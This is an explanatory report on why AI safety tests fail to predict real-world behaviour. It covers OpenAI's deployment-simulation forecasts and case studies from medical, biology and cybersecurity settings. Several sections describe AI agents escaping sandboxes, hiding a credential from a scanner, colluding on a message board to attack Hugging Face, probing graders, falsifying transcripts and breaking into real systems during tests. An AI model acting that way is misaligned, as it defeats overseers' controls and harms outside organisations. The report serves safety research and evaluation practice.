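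| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer who assumed no change would have missed this increase. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.4 would make up facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but the real rate went up.

In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed less. Assuming no change is naturally fairly accurate when a rate changes little, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates those will be. So the simulation seems more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating every rate precisely.

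The comparison with Challenging Prompts is also weaker evidence than a forecast made entirely in advance. The team registered its predictions before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The simulation's forecasts of rates were still more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say that this final result shouldn't count as confirmation. The studies of the earlier releases were all retrospective.

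For an upper limit, the direction of the errors matters most. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 12 of the 20 categories. Multiplying every forecast by four would have given limits that held in 19 categories, but nobody knew in advance to use four. The remaining category, calculator hacking, would still have exceeded its limit by a factor of about five.

### Why some forecasts missed

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had carried out a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21.

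Such an error can occur because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since the use was the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the environment. To show the effect of the change in use, they then compared those results with GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from GPT-5.2.

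Differences between the test environment and the product's environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT. It says it has since fixed this, and forecasts for later models could show whether the fix worked.

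This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulated environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the two kinds of error can cancel out, so fixing the environment could make some forecasts worse.

Use also changes while a model is available. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods to get a broad range of conversations, but they now think the most recent data might have worked better.

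### Whether the model noticed the simulation

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder to recognise. To check this with GPT-5.2, the researchers had a separate copy of the model judge whether each record came from a test. They then used monitors to search the model's reasoning for explicit mentions of an alignment test and for metagaming, or reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

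| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Mentions of being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

All three rates in the simulation were within 2.6 times the rates in real conversations. The traditional tests were often recognizable as tests because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

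In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model has to continue conversations that another model began, and it might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. One of the forecasts suggests this wasn't a large problem for GPT-5.4. It mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. This measure would miss a model that noticed but didn't say so.

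### Simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools.

The trial used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn from those for which the company had the full state of the code. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

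A GPT-5.4-based judge was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. With the fully equipped simulator, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the extra resources. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use.

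But GPT-5.4 was also the model behind the simulator, and a more capable model might detect inconsistencies that it missed. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look fake to the next, and that errors in simulated tool responses can reveal that a scenario is artificial even if it was built from real conversations.

### A version for outsiders

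Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three newer models each answered 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

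Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. So a public dataset such as WildChat can give outsiders a rough check on a company's claims. WildChat's users were all talking to ChatGPT, so it is unclear how well the dataset would work for other companies' models. It is also unclear how well it would work for agents that use many tools.

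### Why the method can't bound rare events or new uses

Deployment simulation can only find failures that occur in the conversations it replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one, but at a billion conversations a day in deployment, it would happen about 100 times a day.

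A single case isn't enough to notice a new kind of failure, so the researchers assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The search found nothing new in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Under their assumptions, this ruled out only new kinds of failure more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times a day.

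Choosing riskier conversations and then correcting for that choice, as in importance sampling, could improve the estimates for rare failures. It wouldn't help with uses that are missing from the old conversations. For example, if a new model can move users' savings but its predecessor had no access to bank accounts, OpenAI could replay every past conversation and learn almost nothing about how the new model handles such transfers.

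The same applies when a company puts the model in a new product or attackers develop a new method. Williams and colleagues accept that their forecasts depend on the sampled traffic, and that success with four similar releases is no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Replaying also changes only one answer at a time. People react to a new model's answers, and a more helpful or more persuasive model may lead them to ask for different things. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several exchanges, but this may be weak evidence about models that work for days with few interruptions.

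### Fixed tests, observation and audits

OpenAI treats deployment simulation as one of several methods. Its *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, covers fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and adversarial audits. Deployment simulation falls under observation.

Fixed tests are best for comparing models, because a developer can give each new model the same tasks and see whether an old problem has returned or a repair has worked. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI acknowledges that these tests cover only known risks and selected environments, and that models can learn to recognise the tests' patterns.

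Observation can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. Infobae reports a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. A tester probably wouldn't have written that case in advance. Observation is also the most direct way to learn how often something happens, if the monitors detect it. But unless the developer starts with a small or internal release, the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

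In an adversarial audit, AI agents with a large computing budget try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's audits found models that removed checks blocking their progress and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. One such finding disproves the claim that a model never behaves this way, however many fixed tests it has passed. It doesn't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, and an audit may find nothing only because it lacked the right method, access or resources.

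Observation and simulation provide the most relevant evidence for bounding a failure rate, while audits are better at finding failures too rare to appear in a sample. The methods can also improve one another. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and built new tests from the failures. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This suggests that a fixed test can predict real behaviour when its tasks come from real failures, although the company was also improving the model's other safeguards at the time.

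OpenAI argues that the three kinds of evidence are more convincing together than any one alone. But the three may share a weakness, because detecting deception in audits, monitoring and simulation often depends on reading a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions.

HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of the December article, also reports OpenAI's warning that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough to trust a more capable one. A developer therefore has to check its forecasts again after every release, when people are already using the model.

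## Cases in which test results did not carry over to use

Since 2024, AI models have caused harm that developers had no reason to expect from test results, and have helped people much less than their test scores suggested. Both have happened in trials with volunteers, in released products and in the developers' own tests.

### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025, the best models were outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks, which suggested that they could help beginners with difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores helped beginners succeed in the lab.

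The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the models' safety classifiers were off.

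The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so using the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

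Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the participants with access to a model, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis devised after the trial and estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

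The benchmarks did not represent the real task. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

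The trial by Hong and colleagues is reassuring about typical novices, but it measured an average, and a capability ceiling has to cover the most successful attacker. Participants used the models for only four hours a day, without specialised software, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was also too small. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without a model and 27% with one, but at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

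An assessment of this deployment would have found the gap between test scores and users' success, because the trial was effectively such an assessment. It gave the model to the users in question, with real equipment. But the trial required eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and the results came out half a year after the last session.

### Patients with a chatbot

When users can't draw on a model's full ability, attackers do less damage, but people who need help also get less help. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this loss of help in a trial published in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

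Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient.

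| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI-simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

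People often left out important details when they wrote to the models, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The models also made 2.2 suggestions on average, of which about a third were correct, and people were poor at choosing among them. People passed on the correct suggestions at most about half the time, even assuming that all their correct answers came from the chatbot.

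Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

As in the laboratory trial, the tests measured the wrong thing. The models alone missed the relevant condition about 5% of the time, while people using them missed it more than 65% of the time, about 13 times as often. The gap shows how badly a model's solo score can predict the result for a patient. It doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbots, because many people would have missed the condition without one too.

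Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well users would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients came closer to real users' results on average, but how often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's advice to have an AI model play the user in safety tests. A simulated user can carry on a long conversation, but it may not leave out an important symptom the way a real person might.

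An assessment with real users would have caught the problem, and Bean and colleagues recommend one before any public use in healthcare. However, their participants acted out a scenario and used models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which a new trial could check.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

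OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. OpenAI ran safety tests and automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding. Expert testers talked with the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

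None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the first premise to fail was that the tests covered the relevant risks. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, but sycophancy affected people asking for advice in good faith.

The trial with ordinary users failed for another reason. It was about as realistic as a test can be, because people asked their own questions in the real product. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a preference for flattery may have shaped both the model and its test results.

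An assessment of ChatGPT as a product would probably have caught this problem if it had started with what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI says many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which wasn't a main focus of its safety work at the time. The company was already researching emotional reliance but hadn't made that research part of its release process. An assessment that only repeated the user trial would have missed the problem again.

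OpenAI published no estimate of how often the update gave harmful advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a small rate could have affected many of them. The company reduced much of the update's effect within days by changing the system prompt, before it had finished restoring the old model.

### An attacker's own deployment

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, which was already on the market, to help break into other organisations' systems for espionage.

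Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills since February of that year, starting with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Such tests measure what a model can do with the testers' scaffold on the testers' targets. The attackers used their own scaffold and expertise, which casts doubt on the premise that testers get at least as much out of a model as any attacker will. Anthropic may not have underestimated the model's capabilities, however, since a campaign like this can also succeed because safeguards fail to stop a model from doing something its developer knew it could do.

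Assessing the deployment wouldn't have helped here, because the attackers deployed the model themselves and had no reason to submit their plans for review. Developers can't review a deployment that its owner is hiding, but they can test with better scaffolds before release and watch for suspicious use afterwards.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Before release, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring and found unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

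In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model's sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, should have blocked it from posting there. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub.

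The tests had covered shorter tasks, and a persistent model makes more attempts to get past a barrier. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a model that makes 50 independent attempts will get through about 64% of the time, even if it is no more skilled than a model that stops after one.

OpenAI's safeguards had a similar gap. Many of them checked one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even though OpenAI would never have approved the result. In another case, the model disguised a credential so that an automated scanner wouldn't recognise it.

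A written assessment of this deployment could have noted that the work would last much longer than the tests, but it probably wouldn't have predicted that the model would search for holes in its sandbox. Monitored use by a small group revealed this, but also led to at least one unauthorised publication. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sessions, then replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity.

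### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The same day, its investigators connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox beforehand. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They got online and left messages for one another by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

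METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had done it. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

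Two assumptions failed: that the sandbox would contain the agents, and that each agent would work alone, so that results for one would show what the group could do. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached separately, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. More single-agent tests wouldn't have measured this cooperation.

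The safeguards also differed from those in OpenAI's products. After the incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Putting the model in ChatGPT's production harness, with its system prompt, could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. So a rate measured under product conditions could have been more than 100 times too low for the evaluation, even with the same model. A rate measured in the evaluation would similarly overstate the rate in the product.

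Assessing the evaluation as a deployment would probably have caught part of the problem. OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in much of its training and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and METR didn't check it because OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope.

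An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the security team rebuilt the package service after an outage, but the people in charge didn't know what the message board meant, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Assessors could have decided in advance who would stop the test if an agent got online, even though they could not have listed the unknown flaws in the package service.

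METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified passages, though only on a small scale.

### Three organisations outside Anthropic

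OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges from an outside testing company, Irregular. They were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

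- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and in each it carried on after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning included the thought that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated.
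- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The mistaken assumption was a simple one about the test environment, unrelated to the models' highest capability. The models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would almost certainly have prevented the break-ins, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that it and Irregular should have taken.

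The models had been assigned to attack the target, so mistakenly believing that everything was simulated made them more likely to take harmful actions. Being in a test did not make them look safer, and the same was true in OpenAI's study of whether models heed warnings.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude causes harm in ordinary use. In the tests, Claude was instructed to carry out attacks, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The six runs also aren't independent, because four of them came from a single scenario with an unlucky name.

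Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped on its own. But the three models faced different situations, and the company acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### A test is already a deployment

An internal test is also a deployment, even though no customer is involved. In the ExploitGym runs, the users were OpenAI's researchers, who ran tens of thousands of agents with tools that included a connection to a shared package service. Most of the safeguards that protect customers were missing.

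In good elicitation, testers deliberately increase both the number of uses and the probability of harm in each. They accept this because the sandbox is supposed to keep the severity of any harm close to zero. If the sandbox fails, the severity rises while the probability is still as high as the testers could make it. Better elicitation therefore makes a test more informative about the model but also more dangerous to everyone else.

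An assessment at release comes too late for this kind of harm, and even one before the first formal evaluation could be too late. The earliest message that OpenAI found in the package service dates from May 12, during a training run, and an agent first got online two weeks later. Training is therefore the first deployment to assess for a model that can act on computers.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the Hugging Face breach to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers have no design specification, so they have to decide how strong the sandbox should be before they know what it must contain.

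Developers can avoid some of this problem by working in stages. The previous model's results, plus a safety margin, give a first estimate of what the new one can do. Developers can then check that estimate in a small, closely monitored run before launching thousands of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved in this direction. Anthropic says that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

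These precautions have drawbacks. Developers learn less from a tightly sealed test about how a model behaves with internet access, and slower testing delays the discovery of other dangers. But a test that a developer can't contain can itself cause harm, so the developer shouldn't treat it as a harmless way to learn about later risks.

### Limits that were too low and too high

Only the laboratory trial suggests that testing overestimated the danger. Hong and colleagues found that the upper limit on capability implied by benchmark scores may be far above what typical novices achieve. This doesn't refute the limit, since an upper limit can be too high and still be valid.

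An estimate of harm based on the test results would have been too low for the medical trial, the GPT-4o update, the three cases before release, and the misbehaviour that OpenAI's replay of old conversations underestimated by a factor of 21. The same is probably true of the espionage campaign, although it may be better evidence about safeguards than about the measurement of capability.

These errors don't cancel out. The laboratory trial doesn't justify discounting alarming scores in general. The model did less in practice than its scores suggested because the novices using it couldn't apply its knowledge by hand. An agent that runs its own code doesn't have this difficulty, so the trial gives no reason to discount a cybersecurity score.

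If the upper limit estimated for a risk is too high, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, but if it is too low, the harm falls on others, such as Hugging Face or a patient who stays in bed with a bleed around the brain.

### What the cases can't show about frequency

We can't tell from seven cases how often test results fail to carry over, because we don't know how many inferences developers have drawn from tests. That total would have to include the inferences that turned out to be correct, and the news rarely covers a model that behaves in use as it did in testing. Seven failures would be one in ten if developers had made 70 inferences, but one in a thousand if they had made 7,000.

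The count of failures is also incomplete. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI had reported one, and the two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. According to Transformer, OpenAI appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, but they don't rule one out.

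The published incidents may also be an unrepresentative mix of failures. A computer break-in leaves logs and a victim who can complain. Someone who gets slightly worse medical advice from a chatbot usually doesn't find out, so failures of that kind could be far more common than the published incidents suggest.

A single case can still disprove a universal claim, such as that a sandbox will hold or that agents without communication tools will work alone. It can also show which premise to check next time. The judgements in the last column of the table were made in hindsight, which makes most problems look easier to foresee than they were.

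| Case | Tested beforehand | What happened in use | Premise that failed | Estimate of harm | Would an assessment of the deployment have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in a laboratory, 2025 | Models' scores on biology benchmarks | No significant gain in completing the core tasks | Benchmarks represent the real task | Too high for typical novices | Yes, with a trial like this one |
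| Medical self-assessment, 2024 | Medical knowledge of the models alone | Users did no better than a control group | A model's solo score predicts its users' results | Too low | Yes, with real users |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Skills, misuse and whether users liked it | Flattery and encouragement of impulsive acts | Tests cover the relevant harms, and approval means safety | Too low | Probably, if it had considered personal advice |
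| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Hacking skills on set challenges | A state-sponsored group used the model in real attacks | Testers match the attackers' methods, or safeguards hold | Probably too low | No, because the attackers controlled the deployment |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Behaviour on shorter tasks | The model got around its sandbox and published results | Short tests represent long work | Too low | Partly; monitored use did catch it |
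| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | The sandbox | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | The sandbox holds, and agents work alone | Too low | Partly: the missing monitoring, but not the unknown flaws |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Neither company had properly checked internet access | Models broke into three organisations' systems | The test has no internet access | Too low | Almost certainly, with a check of the connection |

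## Assessing each deployment separately

Several of the failures in those seven cases lay outside the model. A patient left out a symptom, two companies misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning during a set of tests. Testing the model harder wouldn't have revealed any of this. Assessors are more likely to find such failures if they start from a specific use and work out what could go wrong in it.

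Engineers have long assessed the safety of each deployment separately. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. A team assessing a self-driving car specifies the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, and judges it under those conditions. They call most work on the strongest AI models "upstream" safety, in which testers look at dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

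A developer testing against a capability threshold checks whether the model can do a specific dangerous thing, and uses the same threshold whoever the customers are. Downstream assessors start from an injury or a loss and work back to everything that could cause it. The model is only one possible cause. Others include its instructions, the data it can access and the person reading its answers. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be fine for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

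### The steps of an assessment

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For a single deployment, this comes to roughly six steps:

1. Define the use and the users. The assessors write down what the product is for, who will use it, what data and tools it can reach, and what misuse they can foresee. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.
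2. Identify the hazards. For each thing the product does, the assessors consider what would happen if the output were wrong, missing, late or sent to the wrong person.
3. Estimate how likely each hazard is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.
4. Choose safeguards. Removing a hazard is usually better than guarding against it, and warning the user is the last resort. An agent that has no permission to delete files doesn't need a filter for deletion commands.
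5. Test the whole system, with its real interface, instructions, tools and safeguards, and with people like its future users.
6. Monitor the system in use, and return to the earlier steps when the model, the tools or the users change.

The assessors should decide how much risk is acceptable before they see the results. Ziosi and colleagues give the example goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A system can meet this goal even if its model sometimes fails, as long as something else catches the error. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 answers and a separate check misses 1 in 100 of those errors. A dangerous answer then gets through once in 100,000 answers. But if the check is a second copy of the same model, it may have the same weaknesses and miss, say, half the errors, which would raise the rate to 1 in 2,000. Engineers call this a common-mode failure,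 and McDermid and colleagues suggest the concept might be used to assess the guardrails on AI models.

Defining the use is harder for a general-purpose model than for older kinds of AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI were written when systems were narrow. A company that sells software for reading X-rays knows what hospitals will do with it. But if a shop's chatbot is built on a general-purpose model, customers will also ask it about homework, divorce and suicide, and the shop has to either block these questions or include them in its assessment.

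### The same model in three products

Suppose three companies buy access to the same model. A retailer uses it as a customer-service assistant without tools, a software company runs it as a coding agent with access to the company's servers, and a health company sells it as a symptom checker. The developer has tested a helpful-only version, with tools, against its thresholds for weapons and hacking, and has published general refusal and error rates.

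| Deployment | Evidence to reuse | What to measure again | Hazards the model test never addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | The limits on weapons and hacking ability | Errors about this shop's prices and rules, in its customers' languages and in long conversations | A promised refund that the shop must honour; a distressed customer who can't reach a human |
| Coding agent | Hacking ability, as a minimum; any known tendency to get around restrictions | Ability with this scaffold over long tasks; obedience to malicious instructions hidden in files | Passwords left on a server; missing backups; nobody assigned to approve risky changes |
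| Symptom checker | The limits on weapons and hacking ability; exam scores, as evidence of medical knowledge only | How often real patients choose the right action after using it | A reassured patient who delays treatment; a crowded emergency department if it sends everyone there |

The retailer can reuse the most from the general model's tests. If the model stayed below the thresholds when testers gave it tools and a large computing budget, the retailer's assistant, which has neither, should stay below them too. The software company can't assume this, because its scaffold may be better than the testers'.

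If the model exceeded the hacking threshold, all three companies should take that as a warning, but their risks would differ. An attacker might try to reach the model through the retailer's chat window, so the retailer would depend on the developer's filters. The software company would be letting a model that is skilled at hacking operate inside its own network.

Even the same error rate would lead to different decisions for different deployments. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the model makes one serious error in every 10,000 conversations or tasks.

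- The retailer has a million conversations a year, so it can expect 100 errors. If each costs $50 in mistaken refunds, the total is $5,000.
- The software company runs 50,000 tasks a year and can expect five errors. If each destroys a database worth $200,000, the total is $1 million.
- The health company has 200,000 consultations a year and can expect to send 20 seriously ill people home.

The retailer might reasonably accept its risk. The software company could keep the agent away from live databases and make frequent backups. If an error then cost only $2,000 in lost work, the expected loss would fall to $10,000 a year, even though the model would be the same. The health company has no such remedy, because a backup can't undo harm to a patient.

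However, assessing the deployment doesn't make rare failures easier to measure. By the rule of three, the health company would need about 30,000 consultations without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is far more than a trial like the one with medical chatbots could provide. The company would have to start with a limited release, have clinicians check the advice, and expand only as the evidence grew.

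### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their essay is mainly about misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user will do with the answer, and an attacker can leave that out of the request. The model therefore has to help both the attacker and the honest user, or refuse both.

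Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads the victim to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it isn't given the page or attachment. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

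Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They see no point in asking whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes", but they would still have experts attack models before release to give early warning of what attackers can now do.

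Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a convincing criticism of refusal training, and the experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama together produced flawed code supports it. But the argument doesn't refute a capability ceiling, because a model that can't find a flaw in a power station's software can't find one for an attacker who hides his purpose either. The early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want from testing is also largely a measurement of capability, so the two sides differ more in their slogans than in what they would have testers do.

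*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

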